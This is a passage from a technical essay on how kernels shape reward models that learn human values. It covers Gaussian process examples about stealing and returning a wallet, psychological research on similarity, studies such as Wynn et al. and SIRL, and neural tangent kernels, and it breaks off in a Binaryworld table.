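With a posterior standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44, the model also assigns a 98% probability to returning a stolen wallet being bad. The posterior variance doesn't reveal the error because it is computed from the same kernel that caused it. The arithmetic is correct, but the kernel measures whether two sentences share a topic, not whether two acts share a value.

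One repair is to add a feature that is −1 if an act takes property from its owner and +1 if it returns property to its owner. An RBF kernel on this feature, with a length scale of 1, has the value exp(−2) = 0.14 between the two acts. Multiplying this by the text similarity gives 0.12, so the prediction for returning the wallet becomes −0.12. This is much less wrong, but it is too close to zero to be much of a prediction.

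The model can learn from the theft that returning the wallet is good only if the covariance between the two acts is negative. A linear kernel on the new feature gives −1 × 1 = −1 for the pair. Multiplying this by the text similarity gives a covariance of −0.9, so the predicted rating for returning the wallet becomes +0.9. The combined kernel assumes that, within a topic, taking and restoring have opposite values. This works for wallets, but a low rating for stealing a man's car keys would also lower the predicted rating for taking them because he is drunk.

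A kernel can't make the rewards of many acts all strongly negatively correlated with one another. If n rewards each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their sum is n + n(n − 1)r. Since a variance can't be negative, r can't be below −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two acts and −1/9 for ten.

The remaining repair is more data. If people also rate "return a stolen wallet" at +1, the noise-free model will reproduce that rating exactly. For any third act, the predicted reward is then

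10 × (similarity to returning − similarity to stealing).

An act such as "hand in a wallet found on a bus", with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the two rated acts, gets a sensible prediction of +1. If its similarity to stealing were 0.7, the prediction would be +2, twice the highest rating people gave. The model multiplies the difference between the two similarities by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, where 0.9 is the similarity between the rated acts. The more alike those acts are, the more the model magnifies small errors in the embedding.

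Researchers can also re-estimate the length scale. The two ratings are about 3,500 times as probable at r = 0 as at r = 0.9, which is far stronger evidence about the kernel than two comparisons provide. But if the whole embedding has a single length scale, shortening it also weakens the link between stealing a wallet and stealing a purse, so the model would lose many good inferences along with the bad one.

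### Sharp lines

Consent often separates acts that are otherwise the same. "She borrowed his car after asking" and "she borrowed his car without asking" differ by one word. If their similarity is 0.95, the prior standard deviation of the difference in their rewards is 0.32. A difference of 2 is more than six standard deviations from the mean, so the model gives an ordinary moral distinction almost no prior probability.

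Ratings can overcome this, but a smooth function still has to pass through every value between the ratings on either side of a line. Suppose an RBF kernel has a length scale of 1, and people rate a case 0.5 units on the wrong side of the line at −1 and a case 0.5 units on the right side at +1. A case 0.1 units past the line gets a predicted reward of 0.22, although it may be just as acceptable as any other on that side. A case 1.5 units past the line gets 1.20, because the curve overshoots the +1 rating.

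The better solution is to make consent a separate yes-or-no feature. One can multiply the topic kernel by 1 when two acts agree on consent and by some number ρ when they don't. At ρ = 0, judgments of acts with consent provide no information about acts without it. A product is better than a sum, because a sum would make consent change the judgment by the same amount for borrowing a pen as for performing surgery. Someone then has to label every act and decide, for example, whether a nod from a frightened patient counts as consent.

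A smooth kernel may still suit the average of many people's judgments. If tenants were asked how much notice a landlord must give before entering, each might draw a sharp line, one at 24 hours and another at 48. But the share who approve of the entry would rise gradually with the amount of notice, and an RBF kernel could fit that curve well even if it fit no individual tenant's judgments.

### Do people's similarity judgments form a kernel?

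A function can serve as a covariance only if it is symmetric, so that k(x, x') = k(x', x), and positive semidefinite. The second condition means that no weighted sum of rewards has a negative variance:

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0 for all weights a.

Psychologists have studied whether human similarity has such properties since well before anyone fitted reward models.

The most encouraging result for kernels is the universal law of generalization, which the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987. When a person or an animal learns that one stimulus has some consequence, the tendency to expect the same consequence from another stimulus falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them. Researchers measure this distance in a psychological space, which they construct so that stimuli people treat as similar lie close together. The Matérn 1/2 kernel also decays exponentially with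 distance.

Shepard and Kannappan's *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* summarises the argument behind the law. The learner assumes that the first stimulus lies in a region of stimuli with the same consequence, but doesn't know the region's location, size or shape. In one dimension, if an interval of length s contains the first stimulus, it also contains a second stimulus at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. Averaging this probability over possible lengths gives a curve that falls with distance. If the lengths have density s·exp(−s/ℓ)/ℓ², the average is exactly exp(−d/ℓ).

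These regions have sharp edges, so uncertainty about where a sharp line lies can make generalization decline smoothly. The law is therefore more compatible with sharp moral lines than it looks. A reward that jumps between −1 and +1 at random points also has an exponential covariance. But a Gaussian process with that covariance produces jagged, continuous curves instead of jumps, because the kernel fixes only the covariances and the Gaussian assumption determines the shape of the distribution.

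The law also concerns generalization from a single example, whereas people who have seen several closely grouped examples tend to generalize less far beyond them. If one healthy patient has a hormone level of 60, a level of 70 seems plausible for another. It seems less plausible once eight healthy patients have all had levels between 60 and 62. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel does not show this tendency, and its length scale would have to shorten as the examples accumulate.

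The best-known evidence against symmetry is in *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977). Tversky chose 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the same pairs on a 20-point scale in opposite orders, and on average gave higher ratings when the more prominent country came second. In another experiment, people who were briefly shown a letter mistook it for a standard letter 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all its strokes, and 12.4% of the time when it contained all the standard's strokes.

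Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A).

A and B are the feature sets of the two objects, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. If people pay more attention to the object they are asked about, α is larger than β, and similarity becomes asymmetric.

A kernel can allow stronger generalization from one behavior to another than in reverse. The covariance between their rewards is symmetric, but the prediction also depends on the prior variance k(x, x). If a has variance 4, b has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, then a rating of 1 for a raises the prediction for b by 0.25, while a rating of 1 for b raises the prediction for a by 1. The usual RBF and Matérn kernels give every behavior the same variance, so they can't represent this asymmetry.

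An asymmetric measure of similarity also has to be asymmetric in the right direction. The psychologist Dedre Gentner objected to a Bayesian model of generalization because its weights on distinctive features were the reverse of Tversky's. Tversky thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many contexts, though not a universal principle.

His other well-known example concerns the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points can't exceed the distance by way of a third. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If we gave these pairs kernel values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the weighted sum f(Jamaica) + f(Russia) − 1.4f(Cuba) would have a variance of 3.96 − 5.04 = −1.08, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative. With the first two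 values at 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62.

The example mixes two kinds of similarity between countries. If we average a kernel for geography and a kernel for politics, the values become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are valid. A reward model also needs only the kinds of similarity relevant to reward. Someone choosing a beach holiday could ignore politics, and her opinion of Cuba would then be weak evidence about her opinion of Russia.

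Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008), in *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality*, answer a related objection. Tversky and Gati had reported data in 1982 that conflicted with the usual geometric models, in which distances along a line add up. Jäkel and colleagues show that similarity measures based on Shepard's law correspond to inner products in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, where each stimulus is represented by its similarity to all the others. The distance between two stimuli in that space is

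√(k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x')).

For three points spaced one unit apart on a line, the kernel exp(−d) gives a distance of about 1.1 between neighboring points but only about 1.3 between the first and the last. Kernel distances therefore don't have to add up along a line, and with this kernel none can exceed √2. They are still symmetric and still obey the triangle inequality. In reward learning, the distance between two points is the prior standard deviation of the difference between their rewards.

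Raw similarity ratings may not meet these conditions, so researchers have to convert them before using them as a kernel. *Kernel functions based on triplet comparisons* (Kleindessner and von Luxburg, 2017) does this for answers to questions about whether A is more similar to B than to C. It takes experiments to find out whether the resulting kernel helps a model learn values.

### Kernels recovered from people's predictions

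Researchers can infer a kernel from how people generalise instead of asking them about similarity. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) showed people part of a curve and asked them to continue it. They treated each continuation as a sample from a Gaussian process posterior and looked for the kernel that made the continuations most probable.

The first test of the method used simulated learners. The data came from an RBF kernel, but the learners predicted with a different one. The method recovered the learners' kernel from several predictions, but a single prediction was not enough to recover its long-range part.

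In the first experiment with people, 20 participants continued curves drawn from a rational quadratic kernel, (1 + u²/(2α))^−α. This kernel has a heavy tail, with a correlation of 0.18 at a distance of three length scales (u = 3) when α = 1, compared with 0.01 for an RBF kernel. The participants' kernels had heavy tails too. After five curves, their predictions were more confident and more accurate, but the participants still expected stronger long-range correlations than the true kernel contained. An RBF kernel fitted to the same data missed these correlations and treated some of the signal as noise.

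Another 40 participants continued a sawtooth and a staircase, many of them in a reasonable way. Wilson and colleagues reproduced these continuations by sampling from a Gaussian process with the covariances they had estimated from people. For the staircase, those covariances formed blocks, with points on the same step varying together. An RBF kernel trained on the staircase alone learned little of its structure. Gaussian processes can thus represent abrupt changes if the kernel already contains them, which the standard kernels don't.

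The last experiment tested how people choose between explanations. Participants saw five data points and ranked seven curves that fitted them, producing 200 rankings over four datasets. The curve whose length scale maximised the marginal likelihood received 37% of first-place votes, more than the function that had generated the data. People tended to rank simple curves above complex ones, and penalised excessive simplicity less than the marginal likelihood did. This leniency may not be an advantage, since maximising the marginal likelihood already overestimates length scales on average when data are scarce.

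These results are only indirect evidence about values. The participants were predicting how curves of one variable continue, and each curve had a true continuation. The participants' kernels describe what people expect of an unknown function, while a reward model needs a kernel that describes how people's judgments vary from one behavior to another. The same kernel could do both if people extended their moral judgments to new cases the way they extend curves, but the experiments did not test this.

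Wilson and colleagues estimate covariances directly from many people's answers to the same problem, and the same method might work with many people's ratings of the same acts. But their estimator first subtracts the average answer. If everyone rated stealing a wallet at −1 and returning it at +1, the estimated covariance would be zero because no variation would remain. A kernel estimated this way would help predict how one person's ratings differ from the average, but the values that everybody shares would have to come from the prior mean.

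## Do kernels built from human similarity judgments learn values better?

Researchers can also build a kernel directly from people's judgments of how similar two acts are. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tests whether such a kernel helps a machine learn what people value.

The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, adapted from the justice section of ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgments. The actions include stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi after the ride, and collecting a raffle prize. For each of ten values, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100. The values were morality, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, compassion, enjoyability, difficulty, and the effects on social status and popularity. Another 200 people rated the similarity of pairs of actions, also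 from 0 to 100. Each of the 1,225 pairs received more than 20 ratings, and the averages make up the human similarity matrix.

Wynn and colleagues also obtained similarity matrices from 20 language models. They asked the GPT models to rate the similarity of two descriptions, and for the other models they measured how close the descriptions' embeddings were. They measured each model's representational alignment as the Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) between its similarities and people's. The correlation ranged from 0.06 for Doc2Vec, an early embedding method, to 0.40 for GPT-4.

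Each matrix then served as the kernel of a learner that searched for highly rated actions by trial and error. The learner practised on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps. At each step it saw ten actions and chose one by Thompson sampling, which means it drew a value for each action from its posterior distribution and chose the action with the highest value. It then received that action's average human rating plus a little noise. Afterwards it chose among the other 25 actions, which it had never tried. The kernel stayed fixed throughout, whereas a neural reward model can adjust its embedding during training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a poor starting representation would matter after a neural model had been trained.

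### Which errors in a kernel cost most?

Gaussian process regression without noise predicts the rating of a new action as

k*ᵀK⁻¹y,

where y lists the ratings of the old actions, K contains the similarities among them, and k* contains their similarities to the new action. Suppose there are two old actions with ratings y₁ and y₂, prior variance 1 and similarity c to each other, and that the new action has similarity g to both. The prediction is then

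g(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c).

An error of ε in g, the new action's similarity to each old one, changes the prediction by ε(y₁ + y₂)/(1 + c). The same error in c, the similarity between the two old actions, changes it by that amount times g/(1 + c′), where c′ is the mistaken value of c. This factor is below 1 whenever the similarities are between 0 and 1, so the error in c has a smaller effect. If both ratings are 1 and the true similarities are all 0.5, the correct prediction is 0.67. Overstating g as 0.7 raises the prediction to 0.93, while overstating c as 0.7 lowers it only to 0.59. Wynn and colleagues conclude that misjudging how new actions relate to old ones does more harm than misjudging how the old ones relate to each other.

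The derivation rests on strong assumptions:

- The ratings contain no noise, and every action has the same prior variance.
- A new action is equally similar to every old one.
- If there are more than two old actions, they are all equally similar to one another.
- The entries of each kernel are independent draws with mean zero and the same variance σ².

The last assumption connects the size of the errors to the correlation ρ between the learner's kernel and the human kernel. The typical gap between the two kernels is then σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which is 1.1σ at a correlation of 0.4. The entries of a real kernel can't be independent, since among any three items, two of the similarities limit the third, as with Jamaica, Cuba and Russia.

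The conclusion also weakens as the number of old actions grows. For n old actions, the prediction under these assumptions is g times the sum of the ratings, divided by 1 + (n − 1)c. (Wynn and colleagues' general formula is different and doesn't reduce to their own two-action formula when n is 2.) If all the similarities are 0.4, a small error in c changes the prediction 29% as much as the same error in g when there are two old actions, but 91% as much when there are 25.

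The conclusion can reverse when the old actions have opposite ratings. In the earlier example of stealing and returning a wallet, the model predicted +1 for handing in a wallet found on a bus. Raising the similarity between that act and returning a wallet by 0.05 changes the prediction to +1.5, while raising the similarity between stealing and returning by the same amount, from 0.9 to 0.95, changes it to +2.

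### The synthetic runs

Wynn and colleagues first ran simulations with 50 invented actions, each with a random morality score between −3 and 3. They set the similarity of two actions to 6 minus the difference between their scores. To lower the alignment, they replaced some scores with random ones before computing the similarities. The learner continued until it had chosen the best available action five times in a row.

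The table gives the correlations with alignment that Wynn and colleagues report over more than 2,300 runs. Support vector regression is a kernel method that ignores errors below a set size.

| Method | Average reward | Immoral actions | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 0.75 | −0.80 | −0.74 |
| Kernel regression | 0.71 | −0.75 | −0.72 |
| Gaussian process regression | 0.65 | −0.70 | −0.61 |

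All three methods did better with better-aligned kernels, but when alignment was low enough, they did worse than plain Thompson sampling, which uses no kernel and learns about each action separately. A learner with a poorly aligned kernel applies what it learned about one action to unrelated actions.

These runs provide little evidence about human similarity judgments, because Wynn and colleagues computed the kernel from the same scores that the learner had to find. Two invented actions were similar exactly when they had similar values, so the kernel showed which actions were equally good, and the learner unsurprisingly did well. The runs don't test whether people's similarity ratings contain that information.

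### Results for ten human values

When the learner used the human similarity matrix as its kernel, its choices had an average morality rating of 80 during practice and 71 on the held-out actions. The next table gives the correlation between alignment and average reward for the language models' matrices. "Old" actions are the 25 used for practice, and "new" actions are the 25 held out.

| Value | Practice, alignment on all pairs | Held-out, all pairs | Held-out, old–old pairs | Held-out, old–new pairs |
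|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
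| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten values, better-aligned kernels generalised better to the held-out actions. They also led to fewer bad choices (actions that people rated below 50) among those actions, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.69. Alignment on old–new pairs predicted success better than alignment on old–old pairs, as the derivation suggests. Part of the difference may be due to noise, since there are 625 old–new pairs and only 300 old–old pairs. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because alignment on all 1,225 pairs also predicted success less well than alignment on the old–new pairs.

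During practice, learners with better-aligned kernels made slightly more bad choices for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues found that these learners chose more actions rated just under 50 but far fewer rated near zero.

The exception is difficulty, where better alignment went with worse results on held-out actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on a person's own abilities for a shared representation to capture it. Or the people who rated similarity may not have been thinking about difficulty. Still, the human matrix did fairly well on this value, averaging 66 on the held-out actions.

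The correlations come from many runs, but those runs reuse the same 20 or so matrices, and a model with better alignment may also be better in other ways. Wynn and colleagues got more direct evidence by gradually moving each model's matrix toward the human one, which improved performance for every model. In an earlier version of the study, they instead corrupted the human matrix step by step. The correlation between alignment and average reward was then 0.89, compared with 0.24 across the language models. GPT-3.5, for example, had an alignment of 0.15, yet its matrix worked well as a kernel.

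As a control, Wynn and colleagues built a kernel from the number of characters in each description. On morality it averaged 44 in practice and 52 on held-out actions, far below the human matrix. When the reward was the length of the description, the length kernel scored higher in practice, 80 against 70, but on held-out actions it averaged 44 against 48 for the human matrix. They attribute the held-out result to a few unlucky splits of the actions. The control shows that the human matrix isn't a better kernel for every purpose, but outperforming a character count is only weak evidence that a kernel captures values.

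The practice phase is a weaker test than the held-out phase. The noise in the rewards had a standard deviation of only 1 on a 100-point scale, so trying each of the 25 actions once should have been nearly enough to identify the best one. Yet with the length kernel, the learner picked immoral actions in 594 of 1,000 steps. Presumably the method smoothed so heavily that the kernel outweighed the ratings the learner had already received. A Gaussian process with a low noise setting would mostly avoid this, whatever its kernel.

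The raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the 50 actions all concern one kind of moral question. Wynn and colleagues present the task as a model of personalization, but the learner had to match the average of 20 people's ratings, so the task doesn't show that a shared kernel helps with an individual whose values differ from the average.

A similarity matrix also leaves out knowledge that a language model already has. Wynn and colleagues gave nine chat models a list of past actions and rewards and let the models choose actions themselves. Most averaged less than one immoral choice, and alignment correlated only 0.10 with reward. These models had learned about everyday morality during training, while the kernel learner started with no information about whether theft was good or bad.

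### Which two of these three are most alike?

The human similarity matrix covers only 50 actions, so to score new behaviors, a model has to learn to predict what people will find similar. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to do this for robot trajectories. They showed a person three trajectories and asked which two were most alike, because people are better at relative judgments than at putting a number on similarity.

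Suppose someone answers that A and B are more alike than either is to C. The training loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings and α is a margin. If α = 1, d(A, B) = 1, d(A, C) = 3 and d(B, C) = 1.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.5. Training then moves B closer to A and further from C. Once C is far enough from both, the loss is zero and the answer has no further effect.

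An RBF kernel on these embeddings would define a Gaussian process over them. Bobu and colleagues instead freeze the embedding and train a small neural network on top of it, using comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model. Their results show what similarity answers add to a representation, but not how well kernel methods use it.

They tested the method in two simulated environments. In the first, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid with two obstacles and a laptop, and 19 numbers describe each trajectory. In the second, a robot arm with seven joints moves over a table near a laptop and a person, and 2,037 numbers describe each trajectory. The rewards in each environment are weighted sums of only four features. For the arm, these are its height above the table, whether it holds its load upright, and its distances from the laptop and the person. A simulated person answers similarity questions by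 comparing the same four features, so the answers are relevant to the reward by construction, as in the synthetic runs of Wynn and colleagues. Here, though, the weights a person puts on the features can't be inferred from the answers.

Bobu and colleagues compared SIRL with four other ways to get an embedding:

- an autoencoder, which learns to compress trajectories and reconstruct them without human input
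- a network trained on comparisons from 10 or 50 simulated people with different preferences
- a network trained on comparisons from one simulated person who weighs all features equally
- an untrained network with random weights

The networks trained on comparisons received the same number of answers as SIRL, between 100 and 1,000. Each embedding was then used to learn 20 new reward functions, each from 10 to 190 further comparisons.

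With 1,000 answers, SIRL predicted new preferences best in both environments. With 100 answers in the arm environment, it performed at chance when trained from scratch and no better than the autoencoder when it started from one. The untrained network often beat the networks trained on comparisons. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those networks learned features that only correlated with the preferences in their training data, and that a wrongly biased embedding is worse than a random one.

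They then recruited ten people, most with a technical background, to teach the arm about two features, the distances to the table and the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity questions, and the network learned from all 1,000 answers. Each person then made 100 comparisons according to an assigned preference, such as staying high above the table because there was smoke in the kitchen. The SIRL embedding predicted the two features with half the error of the untrained network. It also predicted people's comparisons better (p = 0.02), including those of people whose similarity answers it had not been trained on (p = 0.04). The improvement was much smaller than in simulation.

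Some participants found it hard to say which trajectories were most alike when one pair matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. They had to decide which feature mattered more, so their similarity judgments may already have contained preferences. The experimenters had also told them which two features mattered. A person who notices something else about a robot's movements might group the movements differently.

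### Similarity questions or more comparisons?

Collecting similarity judgments can take more work than rating the values directly. The 200 people in the study by Wynn and colleagues made 28,000 similarity judgments, while rating all 50 actions on all ten values took 10,000 judgments. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of items, as *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) points out. A matrix for 10,000 actions would need about 50 million pairs, and repeating questions to reduce noise would add more judgments. Rating everything takes fewer judgments unless a model can learn to predict the similarities from a small sample.

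SIRL needs only such a sample. Each of its questions has three possible answers, so an answer carries at most 1.6 bits, while a comparison carries at most one. But the person has to watch three trajectories instead of two, so the information per trajectory watched is about the same, and the advantage has to come from what the answers are about. Comparisons from someone who wants the arm to stay high reveal little about the laptop, but her similarity judgments can still show that people notice distance from the laptop. That may be very useful to the next user, even though it is of little use to her.

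The simulations support this argument for many users with different preferences. They don't test a single user who answers comparisons about her own preference instead of the similarity questions. With 1,000 similarity answers in total and 100 comparisons from each user, a lone user would answer 1,100 questions, all of which could instead be comparisons. If ten users shared the similarity questions, each would answer 200 questions in total, and with a thousand users, each would answer 101. The study with real people used only the untrained network as a baseline, so it doesn't show whether 1,000 human comparisons would have produced a better embedding than 1,000 human similarity answers.

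Later work tries to get similarity information without asking for it. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025), 25 people customized the signals of a small home robot by browsing thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. The method assumes that two options a user tried out, or two she ignored, are more alike than one she tried and one she ignored. It then applies the same kind of loss as SIRL. Users took 9 seconds on average to try an option, compared with 27 seconds to choose a favorite among three.

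Dennler and colleagues tested the resulting features on 42 new people and compared them with features from autoencoders, pretrained models and untrained networks. Features trained on browsing data let a linear reward model find people's favorites most efficiently in 13 of 15 tests. But for head movements, an untrained network tied for the best accuracy at predicting people's rankings. Browsing data are easy to collect but crude. A user may ignore one sound because it is too loud and another because it is too sad, and the method treats the two as alike. Dennler and colleagues didn't compare their method with SIRL.

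People who can say what matters can also teach it directly. Before SIRL, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) had people guide a robot arm from a place where a feature is strong, such as right above a laptop, to one where it is weak. The feature's value should fall along the path, so a path with 20 positions provides 190 ordered pairs. This is far more than a single similarity answer provides, but the person has to know the feature and be able to demonstrate it.

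*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes the most recent of these methods, FLEX, which edits a list of features after corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model can add the distance to the laptop as a feature, extend it to all electronics, and remove features that don't matter. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the robot learns the weights from demonstrations. In kernel terms, the edits change which trajectories count as similar, so after this correction, carrying a full cup over a phone resembles carrying it over a laptop.

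In simulated tabletop tasks, FLEX recovered the intended reward after one or two corrections. In seven grid-world tests, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is optimal, while a method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people who corrected a simulated robot also thought FLEX understood their intent better than that method did. But the experimenters had chosen the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and a language model can guess those from common sense. The model has much less information to guess from when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. FLEX also doesn't account for how strongly the user feels, so it learns only that the distance to the laptop matters when a user says "stay even further away from the laptop".

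## What notion of similarity does a neural reward model use?

Every neural reward model has a kernel, even though nobody specifies one, and we can derive it with a little calculus. The kernel describes how much learning from one comparison changes the scores of other behaviors.

### The kernel inside a network

Let r(x) be the network's score for a behavior x. The gradient ∇r(x) lists how fast that score would change if each weight in the network changed. Suppose someone prefers A to B. With the usual loss, −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

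Δw = ηq(∇r(A) − ∇r(B)),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and q is the probability that the model gave to the opposite answer. A small change in the weights changes the score of any behavior x by about ∇r(x)·Δw. Therefore

Δr(x) ≈ ηq[Θ(x, A) − Θ(x, B)],

Θ(x, x') = ∇r(x)·∇r(x').

Θ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when changing the same weights moves both scores in the same direction, and negative when it moves them in opposite directions. Apart from the step size, this formula is the same as the one that gave the reward of a third behavior in the earlier Gaussian process example.

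If training changes only the reward head, the gradient is the embedding, so Θ is the linear kernel on the embedding. Training the lower layers too adds a term to Θ for each layer. Two responses can then be similar because the same change to an early layer would raise both scores, even if their final embeddings have little in common.

Unlike an ordinary kernel, Θ depends on the weights, so it can change during training. A toy network shows how. Suppose it puts two weights in series on each feature:

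r(x) = Σ uᵢvᵢxᵢ,

Θ(x, x') = Σ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²)xᵢxᵢ'.

Suppose all the weights start at 0.1 and people's choices depend only on the first feature, politeness. Training might raise u₁ and v₁ to 1 and leave the other weights near 0.1. The kernel's weight on politeness then rises from 0.02 to 2, while its weight on every other feature stays near 0.02. After that, how much a new comparison changes another response's score depends almost entirely on how polite the responses are. This kind of change in the kernel is called feature learning.

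### When the kernel stays fixed

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that feature learning disappears in fully connected networks with random starting weights as the number of units in each hidden layer goes to infinity. In that limit, the untrained network is a draw from a Gaussian process. Θ stays constant throughout training because, with so many units, each one has to change only slightly for the output to change a lot.

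The limiting kernel depends only on the number of layers, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. Training on human judgments, even millions of them, therefore doesn't change which inputs a network in this limit treats as similar. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes later results showing that a wide enough network also makes about the same errors on new data as the corresponding kernel method.

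Reward models for text start from pretrained weights instead of random ones, so pretraining has already shaped Θ. If fine-tuning is light enough to leave the gradients nearly unchanged, the reward model behaves like a kernel method whose kernel comes from pretraining. That would fit the finding of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Heavier fine-tuning changes the kernel. Developers can check which case applies by comparing Θ for the same pairs of responses before and after fine-tuning.

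Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes a broader claim that doesn't depend on width. If the steps are infinitely small, one can add up their effects exactly. For a reward model, his argument gives

r(x) = r₀(x) + Σ ∫ q(t)[Θₜ(x, A) − Θₜ(x, B)] dt,

where r₀ is the untrained model, the sum runs over all comparisons (A, B), and t is training time. Domingos calls the tangent kernel added up over training the path kernel. His formula shows that the comparisons affect a new score only through gradient similarities.

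Domingos's result is weaker than his paper's title suggests. An ordinary kernel machine gives each training example one weight and uses it for every prediction, but the weights in his formula, as he acknowledges, depend on x, the behavior being scored. The path kernel also depends on the course of training, so nobody can write it down in advance.

He also argues that the result casts doubt on whether deep networks discover new representations, since gradient descent only selects features from the gradients of a predefined function. But this selection can change the kernel substantially. In the toy network, it made the kernel a hundred times more sensitive to politeness than to anything else, and a fixed kernel can't adapt in this way.

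### Why learned features can need less data

Suppose each behavior has 1,000 features, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and its reward depends on only one of them. Two random behaviors differ in about 500 features, and 95% of pairs differ in between 469 and 531. With a length scale of about 32, an RBF kernel gives those 95% a similarity between 0.35 and 0.39. Two behaviors that differ only in the feature that matters have a similarity of 0.998, although their rewards are opposite. A shorter length scale doesn't help much. At a length scale of 10, the similarity of two random behaviors falls to about 0.00005, but two behaviors that differ only in the feature that matters still have a similarity of 0.98.

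This is one form of the curse of dimensionality. With many independent features, nearly all points are about equally far apart, and the distance between two points depends little on any single feature. Over such a narrow range of distances, the RBF function is nearly a straight line, so the kernel acts much like a linear one. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) uses an approximation of this kind to prove that a kernel model and a linear model can be equivalent throughout gradient descent.

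Linear models miss interactions between features. Bluntness, for example, may be good if the user asked for it and bad otherwise. If both features are coded as −1 or +1, the reward is their product, and 1,000 features have 499,500 such products. If the features are independent, these products are uncorrelated.

A fixed kernel needs about 250,000 judged behaviors to explain half the variance in such a reward, averaged over all the products. By the representer theorem, its predictions are a weighted sum of n functions, one for each judged behavior. These sums span at most n dimensions, while the possible rewards are 499,500 mutually orthogonal functions, so on average a kernel method can explain at most n/499,500 of the variance. A kernel designed for some of the products can do better on those, but only by doing worse on others.

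A learner that could test every product would need few ratings. Each noise-free rating rules out about half of the wrong products, so after 30 ratings the chance that any wrong product still fits is less than 0.1%.

Neural networks fall between these extremes, because gradient descent doesn't test every product. It also works poorly when the reward is a product of many features, since getting some of them right doesn't improve the fit until the others are right too. Kernels do better on real behaviors than on coin flips, because the features of real behaviors are correlated and so vary in far fewer than 1,000 independent ways. Giving each feature its own length scale also helps a Gaussian process, but this only stretches or shrinks the features it was given, whereas a network can build new ones.

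### Objectworld and Binaryworld

Adding learned features to a Gaussian process while keeping the rest of the method the same tests how much those features help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) does this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations instead of comparisons. The algorithm observes paths through a grid and assumes that the demonstrator is exponentially more likely to choose better actions.

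They compared their method with GPIRL, which Levine, Popović and Koltun introduced in 2011. GPIRL uses a Gaussian process to model each cell's reward as a function of the cell's features. The deep version first uses another layer of Gaussian processes to turn those features into new ones, then fits the reward to the new features. They measured success by the expected reward lost by acting on the learned rewards instead of the true ones.

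Objectworld is a grid scattered with colored dots, and each cell's features are its distances to the nearest dot of each color. A cell's reward is +1 if it is within one step of a red dot and three steps of a blue one, −1 if it is within three steps of a blue dot only, and 0 otherwise. With 64 demonstrations, linear methods missed this pattern, GPIRL recovered a noisy version of it, and the deep Gaussian process came closest to the true rewards. An RBF kernel suits this task fairly well because cells with similar distances to red and blue mostly have the same reward.

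Binaryworld is much harder for it. Every cell is randomly red or blue, and its nine features are the colors in the three-by-three block centered on it. The reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. For any block with four blue cells, which has a reward of +1, the table shows how many of the blocks that differ from it have each reward.

| Cells changed | Number of blocks | Worth +1 | Worth 0 | Worth −1 |
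|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 36 | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 84 | 0 | 44 | 40 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
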